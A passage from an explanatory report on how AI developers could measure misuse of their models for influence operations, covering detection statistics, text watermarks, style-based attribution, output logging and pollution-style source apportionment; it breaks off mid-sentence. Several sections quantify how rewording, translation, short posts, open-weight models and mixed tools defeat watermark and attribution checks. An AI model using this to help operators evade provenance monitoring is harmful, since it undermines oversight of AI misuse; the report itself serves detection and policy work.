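The last step uses Bayes' theorem. If p is the probability, before the search, that the problem is present, the probability that it is absent after a clean search is (1 − p)/(1 − pS). If 50 of 100 developers have the problem, p is 0.5. A search with S = 0.8 finds it at 40 of those 50 and misses it at 10. Sixty developers therefore get a clean result, and 50 of them don't have the problem, which gives a probability of 0.83. With S = 0.2, the search finds the problem at only 10 developers, and 50 of the 90 clean results are correct, which gives a probability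 of 0.56, only slightly higher than the 0.5 before the search.

The starting probability matters a great deal, as these invented cases show:

| Probability that the problem is present, before the search | Absent after a clean search, S = 0.2 | Absent after a clean search, S = 0.8 | Absent after a clean search, S = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

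Somebody is almost certainly misusing any chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so its developer has to ask whether misuse exceeds some stated level, the design prevalence. The answer depends heavily on the level it chooses. In the earlier example, with 100,000 conversations and a detector that catches one case in five, S is 0.95 for a design prevalence of 15 per 100,000 but 0.18 for 1 per 100,000.

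### The Swedish tapeworm

The fox tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis* can cause a serious and often fatal disease in people. Sweden, Finland and Norway required owners to treat dogs and cats for it before bringing them into the country. To justify this rule, the countries needed evidence that they were free of the parasite. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) applied Martin and colleagues' method to ten years of tests that had not found it. Assuming that at least 1% of foxes would carry the parasite if it were present, the paper estimated a 0.99 probability that Sweden was free of it.

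The parasite was first detected in Sweden in February 2011, the the same month the paper came out. According to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*, a survey of 2,985 foxes then found it in three regions, with a national prevalence of about 0.1%.

The calculation had not been wrong, since 0.1% is below 1%. Wahlström and colleagues had even mentioned that the parasite might already be established below their threshold. They had also tried a design prevalence of 0.05%, which lowered the probability of freedom to 0.54. But a reader who remembered only that Sweden was 99% certain to be free of the parasite would have been misled. A developer could similarly mislead people by announcing that it was 99% certain it had no significant misuse without saying what it counted as significant.

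The Swedish data also show that a large search can provide little evidence. In 2009, inspectors examined 47,310 wild boar carcasses, but this had only about a 3% chance of detecting the parasite if it was present. Few boars would have been infected, the inspectors were usually laypeople, and the liver damage is easy to mistake for something else. Most of the evidence came from tests on a few hundred foxes a year. A developer that runs a weak classifier over every conversation may likewise learn less than one whose experts study a few hundred suspicious accounts.

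The parasite was clustered as well. *Parasites in the changing world* reports that at most 1% of Swedish foxes carried it, but that in some localities more than half of fox droppings contained its eggs. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* describes how researchers chose collection sites by where rodents lived and found infected droppings in all four regions they studied, including two where the parasite had not been known to occur. A targeted search like this is good for finding cases, but its share of positives is a poor guide to how common the parasite is nationwide.

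A clean result also goes out of date. In the example with S = 0.8, a clean result lowers the probability that the problem is present from 0.5 to 0.17. If the problem, when absent, has a 30% chance of arising during the following year, the probability rises to 0.42 by the end of that year. Influence operators can open new accounts in an afternoon, so a developer would have to repeat its search often, at least before each major election.

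Classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, is hard to rule out. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that the EU therefore replaced the status of "free" with "negligible risk" in 2013.

### Planting test cases

All these calculations need a figure for detection sensitivity, which the developers' case reports don't give. A developer could measure it by having a separate team open accounts and behave like influence operators, without telling the company's investigators about the test. The team would then record how many of its fake operations the investigators caught.

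In a hypothetical test, the team plants 50 operations and the investigators catch 10. The best estimate of sensitivity is 20%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. A cautious developer would use the lower end, which raises the earlier bound from 15 to 30 per 100,000. The developer would also have to claim slightly less than 95% confidence, because chance errors could affect both the sample and the test.

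Such a test would make the existing case reports much more informative. If OpenAI had caught 20% of all operations and published every one, its 30 cases would imply a total of 150, with a range from about 90 to 300. That range is still wide, but far narrower than the 33 to 1,000 that the reports allow on their own.

The difficult part is making the planted operations realistic. One of the tests used on Swedish foxes detected 93% of infections with more than 20 worms but only 40% of lighter ones. Similarly, a developer that catches a planted operation asking for a hundred pro-Russian posts in an hour might still miss an operator who asks for three posts a day in a dockworker's voice. The testers also have to think of the tactics real operators would use, and Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

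A test inside the chatbot also covers only part of how investigators work. OpenAI found the Burke Institute through posts on social media, and testers could not publish fake election propaganda to see whether anyone noticed. A developer might instead take operations that used its model and that outsiders have already exposed, and check whether its own investigators had noticed the accounts before the news broke. These cases would be real, but probably easier to notice than average, because outsiders had already found them.

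### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake, is another way to estimate what everybody has missed. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Suppose a developer finds 40 influence operations and a social media platform finds 30, with 6 on both lists. The developer caught 6 of the platform's 30, or one in five, so its 40 are probably about a fifth of the total. That suggests 200 operations, of which the two companies together have found 64. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. With four matches it would have been 300, and with nine it would have been 133.

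The method assumes that the platform is no more likely to find an operation because the developer has found it. In practice, companies share their findings. OpenAI passed what it knew about the Burke Institute to Meta, and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how Meta publishes technical indicators of the operations it finds so that other researchers can use them. Suppose the developer in the example tells the platform about 12 operations that the platform had missed, and the platform investigates and adds them to its list. The platform now has 42, the overlap is 18, and the estimate drops from 200 to 93, even though the actual number of operations hasn't changed.

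Both companies could correct for this by recording how they first learned of each operation and leaving out any they learned of from the other's tips. Other biases are harder to remove. If both companies tend to catch the same careless operators, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If the developer is good at spotting office memos and the platform is good at spotting networks of fake accounts, they may catch different operations, and the estimate will be too high.

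The two lists also have to cover the same kind of operation. If 15 of the 30 operations on the platform's list never used the developer's model, the correct calculation is 40 × 15/6 = 100. But the platform often can't tell which model an operator used. The method also can't count operations that neither company could have found, such as one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers and spreads its posts through private messaging groups.

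### Why incident databases cannot fill the gap

Public databases of AI incidents generally depend on press coverage, so they don't provide a reliable independent total. They miss incidents that no journalist wrote about and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, but 6,129 of them came from a monitor that groups news reports. A developer could have few entries because its model does little harm or because few reporters have heard of it.

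Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had disclosed fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. Only 169 of the 1,901 involved damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. That could mean that such harm is rare, or that journalists report on a car crash more readily than on a slow change in what people believe.

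The entries would be hard to convert into a rate even if none were missing. Allmendinger and colleagues counted each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident, so an influence operation with 20,000 posts counts the same as one offensive answer from a chatbot. The databases also don't record how many conversations were harmless. Drug regulators have long received voluntary reports with similar gaps, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites official guidance against using them to estimate how common a side effect is.

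## Can content found in the world be traced to the model that made it?

A developer can also test whether its model wrote posts that people have found online. With a reliable test, researchers could take a random sample of posts about an election, identify those written by one developer's model, and look up how many people had seen each. That would link evidence of how the model was used to evidence of how far its output spread, which the developer's logs alone can't do.

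### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into its model's output so that a detector can recognise it later. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose between them, but a watermarked model uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the key's choices more often than they would by chance.

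In a simple version of the test, the key marks half of all words as "green" at each step, and the model leans towards the green ones. An unmarked text of 200 words contains about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. Suppose the detector counts 140. The z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is then:

z = (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7

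Fewer than one unmarked text in ten million would score that high, so this is strong evidence of the mark.

Suppose somebody rewords the text and only 50 of the original 200 words survive. Of those, 70% are still green, or 35 words, and the 150 new words contain about 75 green ones by chance. The total is 110, and z drops to about 1.4. About one in eleven unmarked texts would score at least as high, so the result is too weak to show that the text was watermarked.

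Short texts are hard to test even if nobody edits them. The dockworker's post might have 50 words, of which 35 are green. That is the same 70%, but z is only (35 − 25)/√12.5, or about 2.8. About one unmarked post in 300 would score at least that high by chance, so flagging every post with that score would produce thousands of false alarms in a million posts.

An investigator who already suspects an account can pool its posts and test them together. Eighty posts of 50 words make 4,000 words. If 55% of the words are still green after editing, the green count is 2,200 and z is 200/√1,000, or about 6.3, even though few of the posts would have stood out individually. Pooling works only if one model wrote the posts and they don't repeat each other.

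### How often the test works

OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI had set the threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. Detection was much worse for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing.

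Editing lowers the detection rate more. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about textGrain, reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

Other watermarks have similar problems. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), an AI model reworded watermarked texts from two open-weight models. The rewording largely kept the meaning, but detection fell to 35% for one model and 57% for the other. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, reports a detection rate of 91–95% with 0.1% false alarms, a much stricter standard than OpenAI's 1%. As of August 2026, Anthropic had published no error rates for its watermark (The Next Web, 2026), and without them outsiders can't calculate how much weight to give a result.

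Outsiders also can't run the test without the developer's permission. OpenAI opens its text detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it has approved. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Both companies say that the mark does not identify the user.

Some secrecy is necessary, because anyone who learned the pattern could write text that carries it and frame the developer. A study for the European Commission (2026) counts resistance to forgery as part of a watermark's reliability. Even a genuine mark shows only that the model chose many of the words. Someone may have written the original and asked Claude to translate or heavily edit it. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, told 樊 that a watermark can give investigators a lead but can't show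 how much of a text came from AI.

### Images, sound and signed records

A picture has far more room for a hidden pattern than a 50-word post. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, and a trained detector looks for the pattern. Its audio version makes inaudible changes to sound. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and, as Rijo notes, lets anyone check images and audio with a public tool. Detecting a known mark is much easier than judging from a picture's appearance whether it is AI-made, which the Brennan Center found chatbots do badly.

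Error rates for these marks are hard to compare across companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law, calls for testing the marks against compression, cropping, screenshots and filming a screen with a camera. But until there are recognised benchmarks, each company may use its own. A company that tests its watermark against light compression will report better results than one that tests against filmed screens, even if the watermarks are equally good.

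Developers also attach signed origin records to files. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The developer's software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Forging a record in a developer's name would require the developer's private key, so a valid record is very good evidence of where a file came from.

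The record is also easy to lose. Anthropic warns that taking a screenshot, resaving the file or converting it to another format can remove the record, so an operator might remove it unintentionally. Text pasted into a social media post can't carry a record.

### Guessing the model from its style

A classifier tries to identify which model wrote a text by comparing it with the styles of known models, such as GPT's hedging or Gemini's strings of adjectives. This doesn't require a watermark or a key, and anyone with access to a good chatbot can try it.

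In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. They then asked five chatbots to name the source of each text without a list of candidates. The best three chatbots named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, the best chatbot was right only 35% of the time. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

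The best three chatbots wrongly attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues note that this fits Anthropic's reports that the companies behind them had trained models on Claude's output. If a collection contained 100 posts from Claude and 100 from Kimi K3, and a classifier attributed 98 of the first group and 89 of the second to Claude, nearly half of its attributions to Claude would be wrong.

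Social media posts would probably be harder to classify than these texts. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an earlier classifier that told five chat systems apart with 97.1% accuracy. It reached 73.1% using only formatting, such as headings and bullet points, which an operator may well lose when pasting text into a post. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that their classifier was 74% accurate when tested on new subject matter and newer versions of the models. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites evidence that classifiers don't always work as well in another language.

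It's easier to tell whether an AI wrote a text than to tell which AI wrote it. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written English texts as AI-written. But that doesn't help a developer show that a text came from another developer's model.

### What positive and negative results are worth

Suppose an investigator has 200 suspicious posts of 400 tokens each. ChatGPT wrote 100 of them with a watermark, and the operator then replaced a quarter of the words. At OpenAI's published rates, the detector flags 17 of those 100 and one of the other 100. A flag therefore raises the probability that ChatGPT wrote a post from 50% to 94% (17 out of 18).

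ChatGPT wrote 83 of the 182 posts that the detector doesn't flag, so a negative result lowers the probability that ChatGPT wrote a post only from 50% to 46%. The same test can therefore be fairly good at tying a post to a developer but almost useless for clearing the developer. Clearing the developer requires a mark that is in nearly all of the model's output and remains detectable after nearly all editing. If the detector caught 99 of ChatGPT's 100 posts, a negative result would lower the probability to 1%.

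Positive results are also much weaker when the investigator has no prior reason for suspicion. Suppose a million posts about an election include 1,000 from the developer's model, and that the published error rates apply to them:

| Published test | Correct detections | False alarms | Share of flagged posts that are the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 200 tokens, unedited | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
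| OpenAI, 400 tokens, a quarter of the words replaced | 170 | 9,990 | 2% |
| Mistral, 91% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 910 | 999 | 48% |

In the first case, a researcher who counted the flagged posts would report 10,790 instead of 1,000. Subtracting the expected false alarms can improve an estimate of the total, but it can't show which posts came from the developer's model. Real detection rates would also be lower, because most posts are shorter than 200 tokens.

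The users whose text is most important to trace are also the most likely to damage the watermark. A student who pastes an answer into an essay may leave the watermark intact, but an influence operator has good reason to reword the text. A developer therefore can't assume that a survival rate measured in ordinary use also holds for propaganda.

### Where the law requires marks

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a way that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, systems already on the market had until 2 December, and providers don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August.

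The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. It requires most images, audio and video to carry both a signed record and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, is not. An operation made up of 50-word posts could therefore leave no marks even if every developer followed the code.

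About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but the European Commission's published list did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that don't sign must still follow the law if they offer their systems in the EU.

Developers also differ in how far beyond the EU they apply their marks. Anthropic watermarks text from supported models worldwide. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, and businesses that build on its models decide whether to turn the watermark on. Operators in Russia, China or Iran could therefore use ChatGPT without their text carrying a mark, so a missing watermark would be weak evidence that they hadn't used it.

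California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after an amendment delayed it by seven months. It requires developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must also check for origin records and show users their contents, and they may not knowingly remove them. That should preserve more records when people share files, but not when they share screenshots.

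China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. They require visible labels on content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels identifying the provider in a file's metadata. Platforms must check for these labels. A provider may leave off the visible label if a user asks, but must then keep records of that user for at least six months.

All these laws increase the share of content that is marked when it leaves the developer, but they can't ensure that the mark remains after an operator edits it.

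### Searching the developer's own outputs

A developer that keeps its model's outputs can search them for a post found online. This has a big advantage over a watermark, because the operator can edit the published post but not the developer's copy. It also works for short posts.

The developer can find an exact copy with a simple search. It can find edited copies by breaking each text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and comparing the runs. A 60-word post has 53 such runs, and changing one word in the middle breaks only eight of them, which leaves 45 to match. Translation or thorough rewording breaks nearly all of them. The developer can then search for texts with a similar meaning, but this produces more false matches, because thousands of people may have asked for a gloomy post about not voting.

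The developer can measure how well the search works by taking 1,000 stored outputs, having people edit and translate them as operators do, and counting how many the search finds. Suppose it finds 950 and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated posts. If there was an even chance that the model wrote a suspicious post, finding no match would lower that chance to about 5%, while a negative watermark test on edited text would lower it only to 46%. Searching stored outputs is therefore the best way for a developer to show that its model didn't write a post, provided that the test edits resemble real ones.

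The records also have to be complete. If a fifth of the outputs are missing, the same failed search lowers the probability only to about 20%. An operator may publish text months after generating it, and the developer may have deleted the original by then.

Keeping complete records would seriously reduce users' privacy. The developer would have to store what its model wrote to hundreds of millions of people about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, almost all of which has nothing to do with elections. Hackers could steal the records and governments could demand them. The developer could store only scrambled codes for the runs of words, so that nobody could read the conversations, but anyone with access could still check a text they already had against the codes. The police in an authoritarian country could find out whether a chatbot had written a dissident's leaflet and, if the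 codes were linked to accounts, who had asked for it.

Under the EU code, this kind of logging is optional and can't replace the required marks. Companies that use it must limit the records to outputs, protect them and delete them when they are no longer needed. They must also let users control what is recorded and how long it is kept. These protections are sensible for ordinary users, but an influence operator could use the same controls to stay out of the records, leaving the developer without evidence in the cases where it needs it.

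Only the developer can run the search, so outsiders also have to trust it when it reports no match. They could test its reports by generating some texts with the developer's model through ordinary accounts, editing them and mixing them in with the suspicious posts. If the developer failed to report matches for these texts, the outsiders would know that its search was poor or its answers were unreliable. The developer would only need to answer yes or no for each post, without revealing which user had generated it.

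### Matching accounts

Investigators can also connect an operation to a developer without tracing every text. They look for payment details, unusual phrases or times of activity that accounts on the developer's service share with accounts on social media. OpenAI used this kind of evidence to link a Chinese operation to the X accounts that complained of compromised ChatGPT data.

Developers qualify these conclusions with words such as "likely" instead of reporting measured error rates. One coincidence is weak evidence, because among millions of accounts some unrelated ones will always post about the same thing within a few hours. Several independent links are much more convincing. Platforms and developers usually hold different parts of the evidence, so outsiders can rarely repeat the whole comparison.

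AI can now help identify the people behind accounts from their writing. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 named the Reddit user behind 31% of recent comments from the text alone. This is alarming for people who rely on anonymity, but the method is less useful against an operator who has a chatbot write the posts, because it depends on the author's own style. It did badly on texts that appeared to be AI-generated.

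### Open-weight models and mixed tools

Most of these methods fail with open-weight models. Developers usually add a text watermark in the software that picks each word, and anyone who downloads the model can run it with different software. Researchers have tried to build more durable marks for such models. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that detectors with a 1% false-alarm rate found only 25% to 32% of marked texts after another model had reworded them once, and 12% to 17% after three rounds of rewording.

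When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no stored outputs to search. The content can then be traced only by its style, and the chatbots in Desai and colleagues' tests had particular difficulty recognizing text from open-weight models. The developer can't use these tests to clear itself, and outsiders who relied on them would often blame the wrong company.

Operations that combine several tools are also hard to trace. In the port city, one company's model wrote the dockworker's post and another's translated it. Even if both companies used watermarks and the post were long enough to test, a test would detect only the second company's watermark, because its model generated all the words in the published version.

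Stored outputs could help if the second company had also kept the text it was given to translate, because the first company could then search its own records for that text. But the EU code limits this kind of logging to outputs, so the second company's log would contain only the translation. The two companies would need the operator's original prompt to connect their records. Even when a developer has the prompts, it may not be able to identify the other tools, as OpenAI found with Stop News.

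## Can harm be divided among developers as pollution is divided among its sources?

Tracing works on one post at a time, and many posts are too short or too heavily edited to trace. Pollution scientists can estimate how much of a city's soot comes from wood stoves and how much from diesel engines, even though they can't tell which chimney a given speck came from. This is called source apportionment. If it worked for text, a developer could estimate what share of the posts about an election its models wrote without tracing any of them.

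### Starting from the chimney or from the filter

An emission-based model starts with the amount each source emits and uses data on wind and chemistry to calculate how much reaches a given street. The port city calculation was a simple model of this kind, but a developer can't measure most of the figures it used.

A receptor model works backward from the air at a monitoring station (the "receptor"). It compares the chemical make-up of the air with that of each source's emissions. According to *Air Pollutant Receptor Modeling*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), these models don't use emission rates or weather data. This approach is attractive for diffuse harm because outsiders could use it without a developer's logs.

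The best-known receptor model, chemical mass balance, uses one equation for each substance:

measured amount = sum over all sources of (the substance's share of the source's emissions) × (the source's contribution)

A source's list of shares is its profile, which serves as a fingerprint. Suppose the first substance makes up 60% of source A's emissions and the second makes up 10%, so that A's profile is (0.6, 0.1). Source B's profile is (0.2, 0.5). A filter collects 4 micrograms of the first substance and 3 of the second:

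0.6A + 0.2B = 4
0.1A + 0.5B = 3

The only solution is that A and B each contributed 5 micrograms.

Real studies measure many more substances than there are sources and look for the contributions that best fit all the measurements. *Protocol for Applying and Validating the CMB Model for PM2.5 and VOC* (Watson, 2004) works through a sample of air taken north of Denver one morning in January 1997. The calculation fitted 83 substances to 11 types of source and accounted for 94% of the 53.1 micrograms of fine particles in each cubic metre of air. Ammonium nitrate, which forms in the air from other pollutants, made up 13.7 micrograms, with a standard error of 1.3. One source's contribution was estimated at −0.25 micrograms, with a standard error of 1.24, so it was too small to distinguish from zero.

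Some of the earliest studies relied on tracers, substances that only one source emits. A watermark would be a tracer that developers add on purpose. Watson warns that a tracer may not be enough if the source emits very little of it or the amount varies a lot. Editing similarly makes a watermark weaker and more variable.

In Portland in the late 1970s, the method produced the first estimate showing that home wood fires were a major source of airborne particles in a US city. The EPA has since approved numerous state air-quality plans that include source apportionment, according to its *Chemical Mass Balance (CMB) Model*.

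### When nobody knows the profiles

Chemical mass balance requires the profiles in advance, whereas positive matrix factorization infers them from many samples. If nickel and vanadium rise and fall together from day to day, for instance, they probably share a source. The software looks for a few profiles, and an amount of each for every sample, that together reproduce the measurements without any negative amounts. Users then have to work out which source each profile represents, using emission inventories and measurements of known sources (EPA, 2014).

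More than one set of profiles may fit the same readings. Suppose sources A and B contribute 5 and 5 on Monday, 8 and 2 on Tuesday, and 2 and 8 on Wednesday. With their true profiles, the readings are (4, 3), (5.2, 1.8) and (2.8, 4.2). The false profiles (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5) reproduce all three readings exactly, but they put Tuesday's contributions at about 8.6 and 0.2 instead of 8 and 2. More data would narrow the choice of profiles. Even so, *Toolbox for accurate estimation and validation of Positive Matrix Factorization solutions* (2025) describes the method as the most common approach for particles and notes that it takes considerable experience to use.

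Researchers test receptor models on simulated data because they know each source's true contribution. Watson reports that in a simulated city with four sources, chemical mass balance was accurate to within about 30%, even when the source profiles varied by as much as 50%. In a city with ten sources, the average errors were about 60% for soil dust, 50% for coal-fired power stations and 130% for background pollution, because their profiles were too similar. The errors for the other seven sources stayed at about 30%.

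The true contribution of each source to real air pollution is unknown, but researchers can compare the two families of models with each other. *Evaluation of receptor and chemical transport models for PM10 source apportionment* did this with 49 independent sets of results. The emission-based models tended to attribute less pollution to the sources than the receptor models did. Results were best for traffic exhaust and industry and worst for road dust and soil dust. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre now publishes guidance on both families, including *European guide on air pollution source apportionment for particulate matter* (Mircea, Calori and colleagues, 2020), which covers using them together.

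### Sources that look alike

Similar profiles cause trouble even in the two-source example. Suppose A's profile is (0.30, 0.20) and B's is (0.28, 0.22). If each contributes 5 micrograms, the correct reading is (2.9, 2.1), and the equations still give 5 and 5. But a small mistake in the reading now makes a large difference:

| Profiles of A and B | Reading | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
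| Different | (4.0, 3.0), correct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Different | (4.1, 3.0), slightly wrong | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Similar | (2.9, 2.1), correct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Similar | (3.0, 2.1), slightly wrong | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Similar | (2.8, 2.1), slightly wrong | 2.8 | 7.0 |

An error of 0.1 micrograms in either direction can make one source look more than twice as large as the other. The total barely changes, since 7.2 and 3.0 add up to 10.2. Watson notes that the sum typically stays close to the truth even when the division is badly wrong, unless the profiles are nearly identical.

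In one test with few other sources, researchers could separate diesel exhaust from petrol exhaust. When smoke from burning vegetation was also present, they could estimate only the total from motor vehicles. Chemical mass balance can separate about five to seven types of source using the substances that most stations measure.

Better mathematics hasn't solved this problem. An early version of the software included ridge regression, which seemed to reduce it. In 1982 Henry showed that the technique was equivalent to changing the measured profiles until they no longer looked alike, and modellers stopped using it.

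Even a good result divides pollution only among types of source, because a city has far more individual sources than there are substances anyone can measure. A filter may show that petrol engines produced a third of the particles, but not how many came from Toyotas. Developers are more like car makers than types of fuel, because their models work in similar ways and learn from similar text.

### Estimating the AI-written share of a body of text

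The closest equivalent for text estimates what fraction of a large collection was AI-written without judging any single document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed it for reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. It resembles a mass balance with two sources, people and ChatGPT:

word pattern of the collection = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

P is the pattern of words in human reviews, Q is the pattern in ChatGPT's reviews, and α is the share that ChatGPT wrote or substantially changed. Liang and colleagues measured P from reviews written before ChatGPT existed. They measured Q by having an AI model review papers from the same period.

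Suppose an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 41 of every 1,000 ChatGPT sentences. If it appears in 5 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, α is (5 − 1)/(41 − 1), or 10%. This estimates the share of sentences ChatGPT wrote without identifying which ones. The actual method used all non-technical adjectives together and found the α that made the whole collection most probable. Some adjectives had become much more common. In the reviews for one 2024 conference, for example, a sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous".

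Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing human and AI reviews in known proportions. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportion, while the best detector that judged texts one by one was off by as much as 11.2 points. They then estimated that ChatGPT had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four conferences. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase.

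For one of the conferences, the estimate rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT's release to 10.6% afterwards. The true figure before the release was presumably close to zero, so the 1.6% roughly indicates the method's error. An error of that size hardly matters when the estimate is 10.6%, but a developer couldn't use such a method to show that its share of election posts was below 1%.

Others soon applied the idea to published research. According to *Transforming Science with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of about a million papers up to September 2024 found AI-modified text in up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI helped write at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

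Researchers can also start with an ordinary detector, count the texts it flags and correct for its known mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists this method as "adjusted classify and count". For two classes, the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example, OpenAI's watermark detector flagged 10,790 of a million posts. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula gives 1,000 posts, which is correct. If the false-alarm rate were 0.9%, the same number of flags would imply about 2,260 posts. At 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number. When the developer's share is small, a small error in the false-alarm rate can make the estimate useless.

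Estimates of how much text is AI-written also depend on the detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two commercial detectors on 1,000 articles. The first had labelled half of them as AI-written, and the second labelled 402. Without a correction, the estimated AI-written share of the same articles would be 50% with the first detector and 40% with the second.

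Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used such corrections on a much larger scale in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million webpages from 71 snapshots of the public web between January 2019 and August 2026. They assumed little AI text existed before 2022, so most flags on older pages had to be false alarms. Their model let error rates vary with a page's language, and false-alarm rates also vary with its length and the type of website. They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026, with a 95% interval of only 22.9% to 24.4%.

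This is strong evidence that researchers can estimate the AI-written total fairly precisely, at least for longer texts on public websites. The evidence is much weaker for short posts in languages other than English. One detector caught only 15% of AI texts in a non-English test, so Visokay and colleagues used it only on pages at least partly in English.

### Splitting the AI share by developer

None of these estimates shows whose model wrote the text, but in principle the mixture equation can include a separate Q for each developer. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) did something very close to this for abstracts of scientific papers, using essentially the same method as chemical mass balance, with words instead of chemicals. They used each common word's trend up to 2021 to project how often it would have appeared without AI. Then they looked for the mixture of human writing and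 several companies' models that best matched the actual frequencies, with the shares adding up to 100%.

Unlike the profile of wood smoke, a chatbot's profile can change within months. Geng and colleagues found that newer models had stopped using words once typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve". The word "together" became much rarer in real abstracts and then much more common, probably because older models underused it and newer ones overuse it. These opposite effects can cancel out, so a word may return to its normal frequency while AI use keeps growing. Researchers therefore have to keep updating the profiles, but *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, from January 2026, still used word frequencies based on papers published before November 2023.

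A profile of a developer's whole family of models may last longer than a profile of one model. Ko and colleagues trained their classifier on the oldest of four versions from each of five model families. The classifier identified the right family for 99.7% of new texts from the same versions and 84% of texts from later versions. That accuracy is good for a single text, but with a 16% error rate, the texts wrongly attributed to a developer whose true share is 2% could easily outnumber its own.

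Newer models also seem harder to tell apart. When Geng and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish between two or four companies' models, its accuracy ranged from 77% to 95% for older models and from 63% to 90% for newer ones.

Watson reports that when researchers leave out a pollution source, the calculation can overestimate the contributions of sources that emit some of the same substances. In one experiment, Ko and colleagues gave their classifier only GPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from. It attributed 94% of texts from MiniMax-M2.7 to Claude and 91% of texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. A network that left out the Chinese developers would therefore add much of their output to Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals.

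Adding the missing developers helps only if their profiles differ enough. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot as the developer for 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% from Kimi K2.6, but attributed nearly all texts from the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude.

The correction for false alarms works here too, if researchers know how often the confusion happens. With the earlier classifier, which labelled 98% of Claude's posts and 89% of Kimi K3's as Claude's, it becomes:

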